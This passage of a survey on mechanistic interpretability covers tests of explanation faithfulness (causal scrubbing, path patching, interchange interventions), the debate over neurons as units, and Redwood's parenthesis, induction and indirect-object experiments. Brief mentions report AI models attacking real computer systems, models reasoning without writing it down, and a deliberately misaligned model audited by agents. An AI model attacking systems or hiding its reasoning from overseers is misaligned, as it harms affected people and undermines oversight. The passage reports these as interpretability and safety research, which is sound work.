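With random ablations, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore preserves much, but far from all, of the model's behaviour.

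The adversarial results are weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 optimiser steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can change the output drastically.

It is unclear how much of this is a fault. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit random interference in circuits that are otherwise idle, so requiring complete robustness would rule out good decompositions. The one-neuron model has the same weakness. Drawing its interference at random gives an average loss of 4, but an adversary could always choose an input on which both features are active, making the loss 2,500 every time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. That is sensible for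 editing a model, but it leaves no fixed standard for calling a decomposition faithful.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Both kinds of decomposition rest on the belief that single neurons are poor units of explanation, which several studies in 2026 challenged. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the verb experiment of Marks and colleagues and found that much of the gap came from the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues had counted any single coordinate of a vector in the model as a neuron, including the coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues used the numbers inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function. That function acts on each number separately, which gives these coordinates a special role that the output's coordinates lack.

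In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. A better way to estimate each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. Neurons also need no error term, because they are already part of the model. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. Turning a single neuron down or up could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

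In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company behind much of the work on splitting up weights, and had helped to find the original examples. One was a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, so nothing was hidden there. He also offers a simpler explanation for the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he attributes its behaviour to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

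Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if he counts positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of things often has a single meaning that has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one thing.

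That last choice matters because a neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" has one function if its history unites them, but a researcher who wants to swap its activations still has to know whether later layers treat the two cases alike. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

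*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) provided better evidence by testing descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a model used it to predict the neuron's activation on every token. Where the neuron was strongly active, replacing its activations with the predictions repaired 73% as much of the damage from ablating it as the best possible repair of this kind. This method resembles the split into φ and error, and it tests what a neuron computes, not just whether it matters. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

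Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each token, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. It also has one MLP that processes every token, which the researchers left unchanged. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that including this MLP raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of one prediction may therefore be enormous, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

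The findings may also depend on the texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for nonsense, for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or for patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Causal scrubbing has the same limit because it tests a hypothesis only on the dataset D.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, approached the question by looking at neurons' outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so they examined what that vector contributes. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has the same effect on the output for inputs that look unrelated. It promotes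 the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel.

This supports treating interference as a small error, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron can serve different purposes on different inputs and rarely serve two at once. The neuron in the toy model carries two unrelated features, but only one in 49 of the inputs that activate either feature activates both.

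Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Together, these studies make neurons serious candidates for the nodes of G, and researchers who propose learned features should compare those features with neurons inside the MLP. But even if individual neurons are readable, explaining them one at a time would not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers writing a hypothesis about how the model recalls the fact would still have to specify which of those neurons work together, and which of their activations scrubbing should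 swap as a group.

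## Results on parentheses, repeated text and names

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers, one that checks parentheses and one that continues repeated text. Alexandre Variengien, who had helped find the indirect-object circuit, later tried it on GPT-2 small. Each test began with an explanation that earlier work supported and exposed something the explanation had left out.

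### Checking parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if all its parentheses can be paired, each opening one with a later closing one, as in `(()())`. The first model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and the heads can use information from both earlier and later positions. A start marker occupies position 0, where the model gives its answer, and the first parenthesis is at position 1. Redwood tested the model on randomly generated strings, 26% of them balanced. The model classified 99.99% of the strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

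From earlier work, the researchers believed that the model processes each string from right to left. Write pᵢ for the share of opening parentheses between position i and the end of the string. A balanced string passes two tests:

- The count test: p₁ = 0.5, so the whole string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- The horizon test: pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position, so no opening parenthesis lacks a later partner.

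For example, `())(()` passes the count test because it has three parentheses of each kind. But its last three characters are `(()`, so p₄ is 2/3 and the string fails the horizon test.

Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. According to the explanation, head 0.0 computes pᵢ at every position, and the MLPs in the first two layers turn these shares into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to position 0. Head 2.1 checks whether the horizon test failed anywhere in the string and writes the result at position 0.

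The first formal hypothesis covered only what these last three heads add to the final sum. For each reference string, scrubbing took the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from random strings with the same result on the count test. It took the output of head 2.1 from a string with the same result on the horizon test, and everything else from an unrelated string. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss.

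Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that a string has equal numbers of open and closing parentheses and that the first one is open. A plot of head 2.0's contributions showed that it pushes the model towards "unbalanced" on any string that begins with a closing parenthesis, even one with equal numbers, such as `)()(`. The first hypothesis left out the second condition, so a balanced string could receive the head's output from `)()(`, which pushed the model towards "unbalanced". When Redwood added the condition, the score rose to 93% and the loss on balanced strings halved, from 1.31 to 0.65.

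Redwood acknowledges that the 88% alone would not have clearly shown that the feature needed correcting. The two features agree on most strings, so few swaps reveal the difference. The score is much more useful for comparing two candidate features than for detecting a small error in the only candidate.

### Specifying the whole mechanism

The next hypothesis also specified where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. The count result was said to come from head 0.0's output at position 1, and the check on the first parenthesis from the token embedding at the same position. The score fell from 93% to 88%. As a control, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string, and the score was 84%. Head 0.0 therefore matters to this part of the mechanism, but only four points of the 88% depend on it.

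The researchers also proposed a formula for the head's output. When head 0.0 attends to an opening parenthesis, it adds roughly the same vector, v_open, whatever the position. For a closing parenthesis it adds v_close, which points in almost exactly the opposite direction: the cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.995, where −1 would mean exact opposites. If the head spreads its attention evenly from position i to the end, a share pᵢ of the attention falls on opening parentheses, so its output is approximately

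φ(pᵢ) = pᵢ · v_open + (1 − pᵢ) · v_close

If v_close were exactly −v_open, this would simplify to (2pᵢ − 1) · v_open. The output would be zero for equal numbers of open and closed parentheses, and half of v_open if three quarters were open. The output thus encodes the share of open parentheses in a single direction, which may involve many coordinates.

To test the formula, Redwood split the head's output at position 1 into φ(p₁) and an error, then replaced the error with one from a random string. The score stayed at 88%, but this is weak evidence for the proposed direction. If φ had captured nothing, the head's output would have been completely random, and the control shows that this would have lowered the score only to about 84%.

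Head 2.1 was harder to explain. The researchers split its input by position and took each position's activation from a different string, requiring only that the string had the same horizon result at that position. Loss recovered dropped to 77%, and the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Head 2.1 responds to a sign of imbalance at any position, so one misleading activation among 40 can flip the answer. A small error in the feature can therefore raise the loss substantially when scrubbing applies it at every position. If 5% of the replacement activations carried a sign of imbalance despite passing the horizon test, the chance that all 40 were free of one would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

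One such error was the assumption that head 0.0 ignores earlier positions. It actually gives them a small share of its attention, b, which depends on the position and the length of the string. The researchers replaced pᵢ with an adjusted share:

adjusted pᵢ = b · (share open before i) + (1 − b) · (share open from i on)

This adjustment doesn't change which strings count as balanced. Strings that fail the count test are unbalanced anyway. In a string of length n that passes, the average of the earlier and later parts' shares, weighted by length, is exactly 0.5. That average gives the earlier part a weight of (i − 1)/n. The adjusted share gives it a weight of b, which is always smaller, so the adjusted share exceeds 0.5 exactly when the later part's share does. With the adjusted share, the hypothesis recovered 84%.

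Finally, Redwood combined the detailed accounts of both tests. A single scrubbed run now mixed activations from as many as 51 strings, and the score fell to 72%:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| The last heads compute the count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
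| As above, with the source of the count result and φ | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As in the 93% hypothesis, with the adjusted horizon test at each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The combined loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of 0.53 and 0.68, so the errors in the two accounts are additive. Redwood had some evidence of a missing path, in which head 1.1 seems to detect certain horizon failures and copy them to position 1, where head 2.0 reads them. The hypothesis treats this path as unimportant, so scrubbing fills it with activations from random strings.

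### Continuing repeated text

The second model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Redwood identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as its induction heads and head 0.0 as the head that attends to the previous token. The researchers tested the model's predictions on web text, following tokens after which copying from earlier text often helps. They did not require the next token to be a repeat, so the test also covered what determines when the model copies.

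The hypotheses in this experiment were simpler because they stated which paths carry useful information to the induction heads but didn't name the variables on those paths. The important paths always received the original text, and all the others received a single different text chosen at random. The loss was 0.213 when the induction heads ran entirely on the different text and 0.160 for the untouched model. Redwood set these losses at 0% and 100%, respectively.

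Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later ends at a second "urs". In the standard account, the induction head's query comes from the embedding of the second "urs". The key at "ley" comes from the previous-token head, which has recorded that "urs" came before. The value, which the induction head copies to the output, comes from the embedding of "ley". When Redwood tested these claims separately, the one about queries recovered 51%, the one about keys 79% and the one about values 90%. Tested together, they recovered only 35%.

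The researchers then let more information through:

| Information allowed to reach the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Extends queries and keys to the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
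| Replaces that step with a specific claim about three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first change accounts for the many first-layer heads that give some attention to the current token. These heads alter the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have adapted to the altered version. Redwood therefore kept what each head would copy from the relevant token but took the head's attention weights from the other text.

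The second change allows longer matches. An induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row have occurred before, as "D" and "urs" have in the example. Allowing the current token and the two before it captured nearly all the improvement possible from including more positions.

The remaining loss came largely from heads whose attention varies with the text. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token. If "Democratic" occurs four times, head 0.2 spreads its attention over all four. Attention weights from another text put that attention on the wrong tokens. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched raised the score to 91%, but the hypothesis then included very little about what these heads do.

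To make the hypothesis more specific, the researchers relied on every copy of a token having the same embedding. A first-layer head that attends to four copies of "Democratic" should therefore produce nearly the same output as one that attends only to the current copy. They split the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into what it would be if each head attended only to the current token, plus an error, and took the error from the other text. They did this for the queries and went back to their earlier treatment of the keys. This scored 86%, five points lower than before, but the hypothesis now made a definite claim about the three heads. A further version reached 89% by distinguishing positions where the previous-token head behaves typically from those where it doesn't, such as after "a" or a curly quotation mark.

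In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79, or about 36%, and the measured combined score was 35%. The pattern may be a coincidence, but it shows how three claims that each look tolerable can together make a poor explanation.

The 35% result rules out the simplest account of induction in this model, though few specialists seem to have believed it in that form. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads, they guessed the result roughly correctly.

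### The indirect-object circuit

The indirect-object circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in an earlier test with mean ablation. Variengien, then at Redwood, tested the same circuit with causal scrubbing. Paths in the circuit received the original sentence, and all other paths received a sentence with the same template but different random names.

In the first experiment, he left the MLPs free on every path of the circuit, since the original study had not tried to explain them. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the model's. The second hypothesis was stricter because it counted only the direct connection where one head of the circuit feeds another. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%.

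One of the two reasons Variengien gives for the gap between 87% and 50% is that resampling does more damage than averaging in this task. Zhang and colleagues later confirmed this difference in damage for the same circuit.

The other reason is that scrubbing tests paths, while the original test kept or removed whole heads. In the original test, an induction head in the circuit passed its correct output to every later part, so the name movers could read it directly, even though the proposed circuit has no such connection. Scrubbing gives the name movers a version of that output from the other sentence, so the circuit doesn't benefit from connections it leaves out.

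The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first experiment and 64 in the second. With 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is only about six points, so sampling error doesn't explain the drop from 87%. But with such a wide spread, the average of 50% doesn't describe how well the circuit works on a typical sentence. Variengien did not know the cause, but suspected that different names activate different structures in the model.

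He concluded that the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, and that many other paths, which have no short description, also matter. The result lowered his opinion of the explanation, but not enough to make him seriously doubt the original claims.

### What a percentage means

The 0% baseline differs between these experiments. For the parenthesis model, it is the loss after shuffling the answers. For the induction model, it is the loss with only the two induction heads resampled. In Variengien's experiments, it is a logit difference of zero. Scores of 86% on induction and 88% on parentheses therefore do not mean that the two explanations are about equally good.

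Changing which loss counts as 0% can reverse the conclusion. The standard account of induction has a scrubbed loss of about 0.194 and recovers 35%. If 0% stood for a model with a loss of 5, for example, the same account would recover more than 99%. The narrow baseline makes the test sensitive because the score then reflects only the contribution of the two heads under study.

The parenthesis scores have the opposite problem. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, a model that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

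−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

The hypothesis that recovers 72% has a loss of 1.22, more than twice the loss of a constant guess. If 0% is defined as the loss of the constant guess instead of the loss with shuffled answers, the 93% hypothesis recovers 48%, the initial 88% hypothesis recovers 9%, and the 72% hypothesis, which describes the full mechanism, scores −113%.

One of the researchers pointed out the comparison in a comment and regretted leaving it out of the original post. The researcher still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed model remains very confident and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. They expected that simply rescaling its outputs would make it do much better than the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this view some support, since the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right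 74% of the time. Tao Lin, who had written the project's software, replied that others shouldn't be expected to care about such numbers without a very extensive justification.

Researchers have raised a related problem with sparse autoencoders. They often judge an autoencoder by replacing a language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how well the model performs. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a linear scale hides the damage, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao agreed that researchers should convert losses into equivalent training computation. Nanda replied that the right conversion curve is usually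 hard to find.

This conversion would make scrubbing scores easier to interpret, since "the explained part performs like a model with a hundredth of the training" is clearer than "the explanation recovers 90%". But it would not show whether the explanation is true, and it suits general language modelling better than a narrow task such as checking parentheses.

### How much must an explanation recover?

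When Redwood published the method, Nanda welcomed it but worried that its standard for a real circuit was too strict. He returned to the question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate with two of the method's developers, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris.

Greenblatt and colleagues disagreed about whether induction heads, in the usual sense, exist. The sceptics argued that induction accounts for too little of what these heads do. One of them guessed that replacing the heads with code for strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of their effect on the loss. Nanda thought the important finding was that models contain far more recognisable structure than they might have, and he did not claim that any head does only induction.

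Nanda's best example of a well-explained part was a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. Restricting the head to copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on ordinary text. Restricting it further, to match a more specific account of how it chooses its targets, preserved only 30% to 40%. The parenthesis model's score also fell as the researchers specified more of the mechanism.

Greenblatt proposed a threshold of about 99% for large models, because crude statistics, such as which words commonly follow which, already account for most of the improvement in a language model's loss. By his rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98%, measured from such a baseline, would perform no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. The missing 2% could contain everything that distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, including whatever makes it dangerous.

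Nanda called this a compelling point but was not convinced that researchers need 99%. He thought that the differences relevant to safety come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, and that researchers could study these directly. He also attributed part of the lost performance to clumsy ablations. For instance, a swap can disturb the rescaling of the residual stream or stop two heads from cancelling each other as they normally do. Retraining the rest of the model around the explanation might remove such effects. The sceptics saw no reason to assume that the ablation was at fault rather than the explanation.

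Both sides are partly right, because how much a loss counts against a hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis claims. If two heads cancel and the hypothesis treats one of them as unimportant, the loss from separating them reflects a real error in the hypothesis. A loss from a shift in the overall scale of the residual stream is weaker evidence against a claim about what one head represents. Neither a single score nor a 99% threshold can distinguish these causes.

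The two sceptics also suggested a more demanding baseline. Researchers would choose a task that a large model can do and a small one cannot, find a circuit in the large model, and resample everything outside it. The circuit should keep 80% of the large model's advantage over the small one. A score of 0% would then correspond to the small model's performance, so the circuit would get no credit for matching it. The sceptics expected any attempt to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic either.

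### Whether to pursue faithful explanations

Shlegeris, the developer who months before this debate had come to regret his confidence in the scores, wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. With scores as low as Redwood's, he thought researchers should treat their explanations as partly correct and work out how useful such explanations are. He thought current explanations might be good enough for making AI systems safe, or so incomplete as to be useless.

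As a remedy, he proposed keeping the score as a target while searching for explanations, but judging the results by a practical task. For example, a good explanation should help a researcher construct inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, or distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

In January 2024, Shlegeris went further. He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much a researcher has explained, and thought nothing simpler could give one number for a whole explanation. But he described its main contribution as negative results, which had led Redwood to abandon interpretability research within months, and he wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy, and nobody was likely to. If so, measuring faithfulness matters little,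 and researchers who use a model's internals should compare their methods with others on practical tasks.

Shlegeris suggested that few others had adopted the method because it is a nuisance to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field puts little effort into checking whether its explanations are faithful. Lawrence Chan, another of the developers, agreed with much of this but replied that the method had worked reasonably well on tiny models. Chan had used it to check an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles.

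The scores alone cannot support Shlegeris's conclusion. If nobody knows what 72% means, it can't show that a faithful explanation is out of reach. The parenthesis model is better evidence for his view. It has only six attention heads and does a task with a known algorithm, yet researchers who had studied it closely still could not account for all of its behaviour. Chan's example shows that a small model can be explained without such a gap, but not that a large one can.

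Other teams have since also moved away from seeking complete explanations. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully and had come to see the field as one useful tool among many. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems.

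Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate past harmful behaviour, such as attacks by its models on real computer systems.

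Practical tests have given mixed results so far. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but AI agents with access to these autoencoders did better than agents without them at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

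By contrast, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from tools that read activations. Agents with these tools were no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's unexpected behaviour than agents that had only read the transcript.

Practical tests like these measure whether a tool helps with a particular task, which is the evidence Shlegeris wanted. They do not replace a test of faithfulness, because a description can help an investigator and still be wrong about the mechanism. This matters most if someone later relies on the description in a situation the practical test did not cover.

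Some researchers still consider the original goal realistic. Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than he had feared, because most neurons can be understood without first untangling the network. He proposes having AI agents run large numbers of experiments on a network's neurons and circuits. This could remove much of the labour that slowed Redwood's tests, where researchers had to refine each hypothesis by hand. The agents would still need a way to decide when a hypothesis is good enough, and the experiments on parentheses, induction and names do not provide one.

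## How path patching, interchange interventions and local checks differ from causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is one of several tests that swap activations and check the effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces these tests to two lines of research. Interchange interventions came from the theory of causal abstraction. Path patching builds on causal mediation analysis, which studies which intermediate steps carry an effect from a cause to an outcome. The tests differ in what a hypothesis must state and in which values they compare, so the same explanation can pass one test and fail another.

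### Path patching

Wang and colleagues first used path patching to measure how one attention head influences another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output. In path patching, the hypothesis is only that the paths in a set P matter for the behaviour and all other paths do not. It does not specify what any part of the network computes.

The test uses two inputs, a reference input x_r and a counterfactual input x_c. In the treeified model, where every path has its own copy of the input, each copy receives one of the two:

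xᵢ = x_r if path i is in P, and x_c otherwise

If the hypothesis is right, the output is the same as when every path receives x_r. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the departure from this with the average unexplained effect, or AUE:

AUE = average over pairs (x_r, x_c) of δ(G(x_r), G_T(x₁, …, x_N))

Here δ is any measure of the difference between two outputs. Dividing by the average total effect (ATE), which is the change when every path receives x_c, puts the result on a scale:

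proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

For example, suppose replacing the whole input changes the loss by 0.8 on average, and replacing it only on the supposedly unimportant paths changes the loss by 0.2. The hypothesis then explains 75% of the effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call path patching a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Important paths always keep the original input, so the test cannot detect a wrong claim about what an important part represents, but each run needs only two inputs, however many paths are in the hypothesis. In causal scrubbing, a rise in loss on one text can cancel a fall on another. Path patching usually avoids this by measuring the difference on each input before averaging.

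Path patching involves no claims about variables, but it can still show what an explanation has left out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model and found that it explained 28% of the effect. Adding paths for the current token and for longer matches raised this to 55%. When they compared the patched model with the original on individual texts, its loss tended to be higher on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared. This suggested that one of the two induction heads also promotes earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the paths this requires raised the share explained to 73.5%.

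The choice of x_c makes the claim more precise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it usually completes with another number. Adding noise to the input of one head lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5%. Replacing the head's activation with its activation for a different number only lowered the probability to 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that a number is present, but not which number it is. A researcher studying how the model uses the value of N can therefore leave this head out.

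### Interchange interventions

For an interchange intervention, the researcher writes a high-level causal model that computes the answer itself, and pairs its variables with parts of the network. The researcher then replaces the value of a variable and the activation of its paired part with the values they take on another input, and compares the outputs of the causal model and the network.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. On the base input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9. Putting the source's S1 into the high-level model's base run gives 9 + 5 = 14. If the part of the network paired with S1 holds that sum, making the same swap there should also give 14.

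Causal scrubbing would instead replace this part's activation only with one from an input with the same S1, such as [2, 2, 6], and the output should still be 9. It never runs the high-level model on swapped values. Interchange interventions also test whether changing the variable changes the answer in the predicted way.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show that a network can behave perfectly and still score below 100%. Their network computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden values and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1:

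h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

If both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05. On the other three inputs it is at most 0.55, so the network's output is always correct. The hypothesis is that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. With the base input (false, true) and the source input (true, false), replacing h₁ with its value on the source gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The same replacement in the high-level model makes both variables true, so that model outputs "true". The outputs differ because the network relies on each hidden value carrying a little information about the other input, which the hypothesis leaves out.

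There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network gives the wrong output after six of them, so its accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. Like loss recovered, this percentage means little without a baseline. The high-level model predicts "false" after 24 of the swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. The network being tested is right on only two of the eight swaps where the prediction is "true".

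Geiger and colleagues also use these errors to train the network to give the high-level model's output after each swap. In this example, one training step raises the accuracy to 100%.

An average also doesn't show which inputs an explanation works on. Suppose the explanation is correct for half of the inputs, and every swap that involves any other input fails. Only a quarter of all pairs contain two inputs from the correct half, so the accuracy is 25%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by recording which pairs of inputs agree after a swap of every variable in the high-level model, and searching for sets of inputs in which all the pairs agree. A researcher can then say that the explanation holds on those inputs, rather than that it is partly true everywhere.

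### Full causal abstraction

Interchange intervention accuracy approximates a stricter condition from the theory of causal abstraction. Write L for the network, i for an intervention on it, and Lᵢ for the network after that intervention. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the variables in H, and a map ω translates the intervention into one on H. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

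τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

"Solve" means working out the value of every variable, not just the output. A researcher can change the network and then translate all the resulting activations, or translate the change first and then run the high-level model. The two routes must commute, meaning that they give the same values for all the variables.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives an example in which 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model contains each vote and the total. The simpler model counts the "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33 and computes whether they total more than 49. τ adds up the votes in each group. Fixing the first group's votes so that 20 are "yes", then translating the result with τ, gives the same values as setting that group's count to 20 in the simpler model. If one voter had a veto, the condition would fail, because the same count could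 lead to different outcomes.

Testing this thorough is feasible only for small networks. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the condition holds for a small network that adds numbers. The proof shows that both computations unfold the same way under any intervention. *Causal Abstraction* checks the condition for a hand-built network that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs, but swapping one intermediate variable involves 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and swapping both variables from separate sources involves 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

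In larger networks, researchers usually compare only the outputs. Even perfect accuracy on every possible swap does not then establish causal abstraction if the high-level model has several intermediate variables. Suppose a network's input is a single bit. Part A copies the bit, and part B also copies it directly from the input. The output repeats A and ignores B. A false explanation claims that B copies A:

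| | Value of A | Value of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-level model, input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, after setting A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High-level model, after setting A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a swap, all the values agree. After the swap, B is 0 in the network and 1 in the high-level model, so the commuting condition fails. The outputs still agree, as they do after any swap of B or of both parts. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, even though the explanation is wrong about where B gets its value.

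This can't happen if the high-level model has only one intermediate variable, because the swap sets that variable directly and leaves only the output to compare. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues treat 100% accuracy over all pairs of inputs as proof of causal abstraction only after removing all but one intermediate variable from the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* points out a further requirement. If two inputs give a part the same activation, they must also give its variable the same value, because otherwise no map τ exists.

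The tests also cover only activations that the network produces on real inputs. If an activation is the same on every input, for example, swapping it does nothing. Setting it to a new value might still change the network's behaviour greatly, but no interchange intervention would reveal this. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* therefore defines "interchange abstraction" as a separate, weaker condition.

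### Checking one step at a time

A locally consistent abstraction compares intermediate values as well as outputs, but it checks only one step of the computation at a time. Erik Jenner, who proposed it, requires the following for every variable X in the high-level model:

f_X(τ(z)) = τ(g_X(z))

Here z stands for the activations that feed into the part of the network paired with X, g_X is what that part computes from them, and f_X is what the high-level model computes. In the network that adds three numbers, one part produces the final sum. If we translate the activations entering this part into S1 and the third number, then add those two values, the result must match the network's own addition.

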